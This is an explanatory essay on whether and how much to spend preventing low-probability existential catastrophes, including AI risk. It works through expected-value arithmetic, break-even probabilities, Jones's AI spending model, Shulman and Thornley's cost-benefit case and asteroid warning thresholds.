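# Acting on low-probability existential risks without certainty

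## What does the argument for acting without certainty say?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) to distinguish such events from disasters that humanity could eventually recover from. The usual candidates are a very large asteroid impact, nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change, an accident in a physics experiment and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact from craters and the orbits of known objects. Most of the others have no comparable record, and nobody can prove that they will or won't happen.

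The definition excludes many terrible events. Bostrom thinks a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. But the definition includes some outcomes that people would survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They add that showing AI could cause severe disruption is far from enough to show that it could cause any of these outcomes.

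The argument for paying to prevent such events runs roughly as follows:

1. The catastrophe has a probability too large to treat as zero.
2. The loss would be vast, and nobody could undo it.
3. Some affordable action would lower the probability.
4. So that action deserves priority now.

Mitigation means action that lowers either the probability of a catastrophe or its severity. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ever happening can accept every step of the argument for acting without certainty.

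### Probability as a degree of belief

The probability in the opening premise is a credence, or degree of belief in a claim. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he compares the situation to standing outside a cave that may house a hungry lion. If the visitor cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for the decision, even if it is empty.

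This seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. A visitor who doesn't know that the cave is empty has a reason for some credence in a lion, but still doesn't know whether the figure should be 30% or one in a billion. Gary Feldman, a Harvard professor of science, made this point about the strangelet scenario, in which a particle collider creates a hypothetical form of matter that converts the whole Earth into more of itself. He told The Harvard Crimson that the risk was close enough to zero to make risk-benefit analysis unhelpful. A defender of the argument has to answer him with evidence about the size of the risk, since "you can't rule it out" is true of almost anything.

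Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century are fairly typical among those who have examined the question, but that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. One of his sources is an informal poll of mainly academic experts. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, though he warns that the respondents may not represent experts more widely. Such estimates are hard to make partly because, as Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or that have no precedent at all.

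### Why trial and error fails

People manage most dangers by learning from them after they happen. When a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules for every other plane. This works because crashes are separate events, each one leaves most of the world intact, and people are still alive to apply the lesson. The last two conditions would not hold in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concludes in a 2002 paper that mitigation has to come before the first occurrence, so people have to pay for it while the danger is still hypothetical. He also thinks human intuitions are a poor guide here, since they were shaped by epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents, and humanity recovered from all of those.

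Smaller events can provide some of the missing evidence. *The Big One*, Edward Parson's (2007) review of a book on catastrophic risk by the American judge Richard Posner, gives figures for asteroids. Objects about 10 metres across strike the Earth more than once a year and explode high in the atmosphere. An object of about 50 metres flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, and one that size strikes every few centuries. A 10-kilometre object, which would kill most or all people, strikes every 50 to 100 million years. Scientists can therefore learn about the worst impact without living through it. Bostrom accepts this for asteroids but says that most of the serious existential risks have no milder version to study.

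Extinction would be a vast loss as well as an irreversible one, even for a reader who counts only people already alive. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only those people. It estimates that 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left would lose about 247 billion years of life in a sudden extinction. Bostrom's totals are far larger because they include everyone who might be born later.

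### What fire insurance does and doesn't illustrate

Expected value is the usual tool for combining a small probability with a large loss. It is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Without protection, the owner's expected loss is $300. A sprinkler system that costs $100 a year and halves the chance of destruction cuts the expected loss from fire to $150, for a total of $250 including the system's price. It is therefore worth having, even though the owner does not believe the house will burn and will see no benefit in most years.

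Many owners would also pay $350 for an insurance policy, even though that is more than the expected loss, because losing a home all at once would hurt them more than paying that bill a thousand times. People often use this comparison to defend spending on existential risk, and it does show that sensible people pay to guard against events they don't expect to happen.

Otherwise, insurance is a poor comparison. An insurance policy compensates the victim after a fire without changing the chance of one. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or to be compensated. Bostrom similarly remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. A sprinkler is therefore a better model, and it is worth its price only if it works. Insurers also set premiums from the records of many houses, but there is only one humanity to draw records from.

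Parson explains what this means for the premise about affordable action. However terrible a risk is, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero if no available measure can reduce it. Research into whether a measure exists may still be worthwhile. If a cheap measure can remove the risk entirely, the right amount is far below the expected loss.

### Three quantities called "the probability"

Much confusion in this debate comes from using one phrase for the chance that the catastrophe happens, the chance that a given effort prevents it, and the chance that one person's contribution prevents it. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

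If a catastrophe has a probability of 5% and a large mitigation programme removes 2% of that risk (its effectiveness), the chance that the programme prevents the catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If a million people contribute equally to the programme, each person's share of that chance is 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in a billion. All three figures describe the same situation, so quoting only the 5% or only the one in a billion is misleading.

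Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, applies to AI the distinction between the chance of a catastrophe, or "p(doom)", and the chance of averting it. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money in return for a minute chance of an enormous good. In Thornley's version, a coin toss decides whether everyone goes to hell, and the stranger offers to prevent that in exchange for someone's wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the chance that doing so makes a difference is still tiny. Thornley concludes that people who work on AI safety cannot show that their work isn't a Pascal's mugging by citing a high p(doom). They have to argue that their own chance of averting the catastrophe is high enough, and he thinks it is.

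The relevant figure depends on who is deciding. A government that funds the whole programme should consider the one-in-a-thousand chance. For a single contributor, the relevant chance is one in a billion, but the cost is proportionally smaller. If the programme costs $10 billion, each of the million contributors pays $10,000, and if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, each prevents eight deaths in expectation. A comment on Thornley's post makes the related point that many small actions can add up to a significant change in the total. Equal shares are an idealization, since in practice some contributions would achieve nothing and a few would matter a great deal.

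### How low is "low"?

"Low probability" covers an enormous range. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* observes that some people call 1% very small, while the original mugging cases involve chances too small to write out in ordinary notation. Engineers routinely deal with hazards between these extremes. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a fatal crash caused by engine failure at no more than one in a million flights, and pilots train for it anyway. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives a similar number, 0.0001% per century, for an impact by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across.

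| Probability | Where a figure of this size occurs | Expected deaths if the event would kill 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bottom of the range that Bostrom calls typical for all existential risk this century | 800 million |
| 1% | Extinction risk this century that *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes | 80 million |
| One in a million | AI Impacts' figure for a large asteroid impact in a century | 8,000 |
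| One in 10²⁰ | A reduction in risk that Bostrom uses as an illustration | Less than a ten-billionth of one death |

The argument requires nothing unusual in the top two rows. People buy insurance and take medicine to guard against 1% risks, and a 1% chance of extinction means tens of millions of expected deaths even if we count only people alive today. At one in a million, aviation is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one in a million chance of a crash per flight leads to a few crashes a year, which regulators can count. They can't observe the frequency of extinction in the same way, because there are no repeated cases to count.

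The last row involves a different argument. No measurement could distinguish a chance of one in 10²⁰ from zero, and the expected loss among people now alive is negligible. Any case for acting on such a chance has to rest on an astronomically large future and on trust in expected value at untested extremes. Bostrom himself notes that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way. A successful objection to acting on one in 10²⁰ may therefore have no force against acting on a 1% risk, and examples from aviation don't support acting on the smaller chance.

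### Some spending, priority, or drastic measures

Writers on existential risk draw at least three conclusions from the premises, and critics often attack one while their opponents defend another.

The most modest version of the argument is that a risk deserves some spending. This requires only that the expected benefit of a particular measure exceed its cost. Asteroids are the clearest case. Parson reports a scenario in which a two-kilometre object kills 1.5 billion people, with a probability of about one in 250,000 per year. That is an expected 6,000 deaths a year, while annual spending on assessing and avoiding the risk was about $4 million at the time. He is persuaded that governments should do more, but notes that deciding what to do, and how much of it, would require a study of what each measure costs and achieves.

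The claim that a risk deserves priority over most other causes requires a comparison, which the numbered premises do not contain. The money could instead go to malaria nets or to preventing a different catastrophe. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a discussion of work by Alexandrie and Eden, classes both malaria nets and extinction prevention as measures that matter mainly because they affect how many people or years of life exist. If future people count in favour of preventing extinction, then the descendants of a child saved by a net presumably count too, so the two measures still have to be compared. Catastrophes also affect one another's ranking, which separate cost-benefit tests for each danger would miss. A research summary by the American Economic Association explains that a society that had eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change should become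 somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence, because its background risk would have fallen.

Drastic measures, such as banning a field of research or putting a population under surveillance, need an even stronger case. Their advocates have to show that milder measures would not work, that the benefits forgone are worth losing, and that the measure will not create new dangers. They also need a fairly firm probability, which can be hard to get, as Parson's discussion of the strangelet scenario shows. Posner had valued a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory at a net $400 million before counting the risk. If the annual chance of destroying the Earth was one in 10 million, the expected loss was about $500 million and the collider should not run. If the chance was one in 500 million, the upper bound that a team at the European laboratory CERN had calculated, the expected loss was $10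 million and the collider should run. Since the only evident way to limit the risk was to close or sharply restrict the research, the decision depended on a probability that nobody could establish precisely. Parson doubted that such arithmetic would ever settle the matter.

Bostrom, who defends the priority claim, is wary of drastic measures too. He warns that governments could use speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall.

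### From Posner to the Statement on AI Risk

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) used cost-benefit analysis to make the argument. According to Parson, Posner made four claims: asteroid impacts, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism are all likely enough to deserve serious examination; they receive too little attention; cost-benefit analysis can help even when the probabilities are rough guesses; and governments should do substantially more. *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, in the magazine Resources, gives his rule of thumb that investment in prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. Parson thought Posner's practical conclusions were stronger than his general method, which Posner had applied unevenly. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would take decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

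In counting the benefits of preventing extinction, Posner had allowed for future people only by doubling the number of deaths. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) counted the value of all future human lives, and argued that preventing extinction could therefore have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely. As an example, Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts. Bostrom's 2013 paper generalized this reasoning and argued that reducing existential risk should be a priority, not just receive some spending. He proposed that people acting for humanity as a whole maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule he named maxipok. He called it a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral ends.

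The best-known recent version is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, in which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared that the world should treat lowering the chance of human extinction through AI as a priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The organization's press release of 30 May 2023 listed among the signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement includes no probability, cost or specific measure, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it and still disagree completely about what governments should do next.

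## How likely must a catastrophe be before prevention is worth its cost?

Economists approach this question by comparing what a measure costs with the loss that it prevents on average. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a programme that costs C would remove a fraction f of the risk. The programme lowers the probability by p × f, so its expected benefit is p × f × L. It is worth its cost when p × f × L is greater than C, which is the same as saying:

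p > C ÷ (f × L)

A prevention programme's break-even probability is its cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk it would remove. For example, imagine a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million people in the United States. If each life is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figure American regulators use, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. For a $10 billion programme that would remove 1% of the risk, the break-even probability is $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $3.4 quadrillion), or about 0.03%. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the catastrophe will never happen should still support the programme, because the remaining 0.1% is more than three times the break-even probability.

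The answer depends as much on the programme's effectiveness as on its cost:

| Fraction of the risk that $10 billion removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

If the programme removed less than about 0.0003% of the risk, it would not be worth $10 billion even if the catastrophe were certain.

Only the product of p and f matters, so a supporter could justify the programme without knowing either one, by showing that $10 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million. But nobody can observe a change that small in the chance of an event that has never happened, so people estimate p and f separately and multiply them.

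The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. If the programme costs $10 billion a year for a decade, and it takes all ten years of spending to remove 1% of the decade's risk, then C is $100 billion and the break-even probability rises to 0.3%.

### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life, the sum that a government treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value from how much people will pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often one in 10,000. Some researchers ask people directly. Others look at what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by one in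 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

These values come from small risks and small payments. The $10 billion programme is well within that range, since it would cost each American about $29 and lower each one's risk of death by three in a million. But the same arithmetic implies that each person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to remove a 1% risk of death. Paying that much would make people noticeably poorer, so each further dollar would be harder to give up. The break-even formula ignores this, so it is reliable for cheap programmes but too favourable to very expensive ones.

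### Jones's model of how much to spend

The formula can tell a government whether a given programme is worthwhile, but not how large the programme should be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes up the second question for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a representative person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which is worth V. The person chooses x to maximize:

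u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, from consumption, and β is a discount factor slightly below one, because the benefit lies in the future. V covers only the person's own remaining life. Jones leaves out future generations in his main case, so his conclusions don't depend on any view about what people owe them.

At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to prevention makes no difference to the total. The utility that the person loses by consuming a dollar less equals the gain from a slightly better chance of survival:

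u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

This is the model's first-order condition. Jones rearranges it so that s, the share of income that goes to prevention, appears on the left:

s ÷ (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk) × (risk) × (value of life)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, dividing $10 million by average annual consumption of $56,000 to get about 180. He assumes a risk of 1% and thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. That gives an elasticity of at least 0.01. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so on this rough calculation it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on prevention.

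Jones supports spending such large sums by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting economic activity, which lost them nearly 4% of GDP. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

The comparison shows that a rich society will bear large costs to avoid deaths, but it can't show what the right amount is. Jones says the pandemic was relatively short and there is little reason to think the 4% was optimal. Two economists who commented on his paper note other differences between the pandemic and AI risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that Covid-19 had a clear link to individual deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear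 what the investment would be. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

### The results and their assumptions

For a more precise calculation, Jones has to specify how quickly spending lowers the risk. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% without prevention, and no amount of money can lower it below 0.5%. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Jones also reduces the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, since the survivors would be ten years older and the benefit lies in the future.

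With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year. Jones then varies one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
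| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective prevention does not always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline, because soon little removable risk is left.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that prevention could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP; 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The best level was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small and prevention ineffective. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not evidence that prevention has a two-thirds chance of being worthwhile.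 Jones told Stanford's business school that he can't give the exact number but that it is far bigger than current spending (Gilson, 2026).

### The break-even risk in Jones's model

Jones also derives the condition under which the best spending is zero. This happens when the first dollar of prevention is worth less than a dollar of consumption, or approximately when:

(fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years of spending) × (value of the removable risk) < 1

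In Jones's baseline case, the removable risk is 0.5% and a life is worth 120 years of consumption, so removing all of that risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The left-hand side of his condition is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. At his baseline effectiveness, the initial risk would have to fall by a factor of three, from 1% to about 0.33%, before spending nothing became best. Without his approximation, this break-even risk is about 0.24%.

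However, the model seems to treat time inconsistently, which affects both this threshold and the spending figures. Jones's introduction values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, a little more than one year's GDP. His baseline policy lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, but it costs 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or nearly 1.6 years' GDP, which is more than removing the entire risk would be worth. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

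If the cost covers all ten years, the break-even risk is ten times higher, about 2.4% to 3.3%. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar spent on prevention buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The simple formula gives a similar answer. Ten billion dollars is about 0.03% of annual American GDP. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, spending that much would remove about 0.011% of the risk, and the break-even probability would be about 2.6%. The same correction would change the rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% a year for a decade.

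Spending on AI risk may still be worthwhile. An estimate of 5% for the decade's risk would exceed even the higher threshold, and counting future generations would lower that threshold. Prevention could also be much more effective than Jones assumes. In the opening example, $10 billion removed 1% of the risk, about 90 times as much as in his baseline, so the break-even probability was correspondingly lower.

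Neither figure comes from a measurement. Jones calls his elasticity of 0.01 plausible, and Lashkari put two question marks over it in his slides. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) asks what such models assume about risk reduction per dollar, and observes that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If a programme does increase the risk, then f is negative and no probability of catastrophe would justify the programme.

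Lashkari also doubts that spending on prevention is separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop the technology, so part of the cost would be delayed or lost benefits. Jones examined the trade-off between growth and risk in a 2024 paper, but the spending model takes AI development as given.

### Shulman and Thornley's case without longtermism

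Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to specific measures to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They consider any event that would kill at least 5 billion people, including disasters that humanity would survive.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI estimates are the most speculative, and the risk may be lower in this decade than in later ones.

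Their measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. A reduction of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
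2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose low values for most of the inputs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would raise the benefit-cost ratio above 5. Also using a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3% would raise it above 20.

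Most of Shulman and Thornley's inputs have some basis in published estimates or official practice, but the 0.1-point reduction is mainly a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. They consider this a low bar, and say that a full defence of the claim would need more detail than a chapter allows. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the measures would fail the cautious version of the test.

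The table puts their figures in terms of the break-even formula, next to the earlier examples.

| Calculation | Share of the risk that the spending removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion programme | 1% | 0.03% |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious inputs | 5% for $400 billion | About 1.1% per decade |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred inputs | 27% for $400 billion | About 0.09% per decade |
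| Jones's baseline, by his own condition | Half of the removable half, for a year's GDP | 0.24% to 0.33% |
| Jones's baseline, with all ten years' costs | The same | 2.4% to 3.3% |

The break-even figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because the calculations make different assumptions about how well prevention works. Even someone sure that the risk is 1% per decade would have to estimate that effectiveness before deciding whether prevention is worth paying for.

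Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics avoids much of this difficulty. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Shulman and Thornley think their proposed measures could easily lower the annual chance from 1% to 0.8%, which would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The size of that reduction is still a judgement, but it concerns a type of event that has happened before, so the measures may be worth funding even if the risk of extinction from a pandemic is negligible.

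#### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. One argument for it, like Matheny's and Bostrom's, counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify far more than most of its proponents ask for, because if the loss is that large, it is worth imposing extreme costs on people today for a minuscule reduction in the risk.

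Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government that followed the argument might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carries even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. A democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies can't base their policy on the argument.

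This is an objection to using the argument in government, and it does not show that future people matter less than longtermists believe. A longtermist could reply that a policy may be right even if voters reject it. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists would lose little by compromising, because a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. They argue that the best measures against AI and pandemic risks would pass the ordinary test, and that further measures would add less and less.

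They illustrate the last point with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of spread, and monitoring would halve the chance that spread leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once a government has adopted one, the other removes only 0.25. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but the numbers are hypothetical, and whether "almost as much" is accurate depends on how steeply returns diminish in practice.

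Some measures, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, would do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments count what citizens are willing to pay for these measures for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to contribute more, but would otherwise accept the amount citizens were willing to pay.

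### Is everyone's death the sum of individual deaths?

All of these calculations multiply the value of one life by the number of people who would die. Chevalier and Lashkari question whether extinction is equivalent to the deaths of all individuals. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to treat the two differently, since a 1% chance of dying is the same loss to them whether or not everyone else dies too. The value of a statistical life is the right starting point for such a person. People who also care about their children, their country or the survival of human culture have more reasons to avoid extinction, so the sum of individual values would be too low for them.

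Actual government spending suggests a much lower figure. Chevalier considers asteroid defence, which resembles reducing AI risk in that one country's efforts protect everyone. She estimates that the annual risk of an asteroid collision fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that American programmes have halved it. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, for a generously estimated $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

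This could mean that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier also considers that the public may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether spending on such an unlikely event is adequate. In a 2023 survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. That fits the second explanation better, though calling something a priority in a survey is easier than paying for it. The estimate also depends on her guess that the risk has halved. In any case, low spending can't refute a claim that governments spend too little. Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, and mainly doubts that governments will.

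One of her reasons is that countries can free-ride on each other. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid this problem because they count only American lives and still find that the measures are worth their cost to the United States. They add that a measure too expensive for one country could be worthwhile for several that share the cost. Free-riding is a bigger problem where other countries can undo the benefit. Chevalier gives the example of a country that restricts AI development, prompting others to take greater risks. The restriction would then remove a smaller fraction of the risk than it seemed to, so its break-even probability would be higher.

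### Why several catastrophes need a joint assessment

The break-even formula treats each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that treating dangers separately can lead to the wrong decision when prevention is expensive. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve society's consumption unless society pays to avert it. Under a standard assumption about how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poor, society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one of them. Averting either one costs 35%, so each project is worth its cost when judged separately.

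Society should still avert only one of the two catastrophes. It would give up at most 60% of its consumption to avert both, not 80%, because sacrifices hurt more as people get poorer. After giving up 40% for the first, it would give up at most another 20 points of the remaining 60, or 33%, which is less than the 35% that the second project costs.

Background risk has the opposite effect, as in the earlier case of climate change and asteroid defence. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay 33% to avert it instead of 40%, because people would expect to be richer and the loss would hurt them less.

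There is no simple way to rank the projects either. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes where society should avert the first if it can avert only one, but the best policy overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone. They also apply the method to seven real dangers, using inputs they describe as speculative and largely illustrative. On one assumption about how strongly people dislike large losses, society should avert five of them but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. On a stronger assumption, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, each rejected project would have passed the test if judged alone.

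This matters more when total spending is larger. Martin and Pindyck accept that the usual rule works when projects are small relative to the economy and not too numerous. It also works when utility is the logarithm of consumption. A $10 billion programme costs about 0.03% of a year's American GDP, and Shulman and Thornley's measures cost about 0.13% a year. Neither would make people poor enough to change the value of other projects much. Spending 8% or 16% of GDP on AI risk alone would do so, and a government considering that would have to decide at the same time what to do about pandemics and nuclear war.

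The catastrophes in the main model of *Averting Catastrophes* also differ from extinction because they reduce consumption and can recur, so there are always survivors who benefit from averting the next one. One extinction risk can reduce the value of preventing another, since asteroid defence benefits nobody after a nuclear war has killed everyone.

### Does a higher extinction risk weaken the case for prevention?

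*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a humanity that faces a constant chance M of extinction in each period, while each person has a separate chance m of dying. Someone who cares only about their own consumption multiplies the value of next period's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can largely disregard m, because children replace the people who die. If the population is stable, the multiplier becomes 1 − M. Extinction would leave no descendants, so M remains in the multiplier however much people care about later generations.

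A higher M therefore makes the future count for less. At an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps about 95% of its value. At 1% it keeps about 60%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. They suggest that this helps explain why governments neglect such risks. Their evidence is the model, and they don't test whether people who learn of a greater danger behave this way.

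They allow one exception. If people believe a measure will lower the extinction risk, they can approve it and revise M downwards at the same time. This is a large exception, since prevention is meant to lower that risk. The paradox is more convincing for the dangers that a measure leaves in place. A programme against pandemics is worth less if AI or nuclear war is likely to destroy humanity soon anyway.

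The result also depends on the danger being permanent. Jones assumes a single period of danger, after which survivors are safe, and in his model a higher risk justifies more spending. He notes that other extinction risks could enter through the discount factor β, and that they would change the results little if they are small. Over short periods, even a fairly large risk makes only a modest difference. With a background extinction risk of 1% a year, a benefit due in ten years loses about 10% of its value, which would raise a break-even probability of 0.03% to only about 0.033%. A benefit due in a hundred years loses about 63%, so discounting is a much stronger objection to projects that would take generations to produce benefits.

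## How much evidence do institutions require before acting on rare disasters?

Most institutions set a probability threshold in advance and act when an estimate crosses it, rather than calculating a break-even probability for each possible disaster. The thresholds vary widely, partly because they trigger different actions. Astronomers send out a warning about an asteroid when its chance of impact reaches 1%, while the American nuclear regulator's goal is to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below 0.01% a year.

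### Thresholds for asteroids

Two international groups with United Nations backing handle asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to send a spacecraft. The conditions for action, which SMPAG's members accepted in 2017, appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*:

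| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Planning begins on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late. The 20-metre limit is a response to the object of about 18 metres that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people.

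Although space missions are expensive, planning for one starts at a lower probability than planning for an evacuation. Studying a mission is cheap compared with launching one, and a spacecraft can take years to build. Emergency planners also need to know roughly where an asteroid would land, which is clearer by the time the probability reaches 10%.

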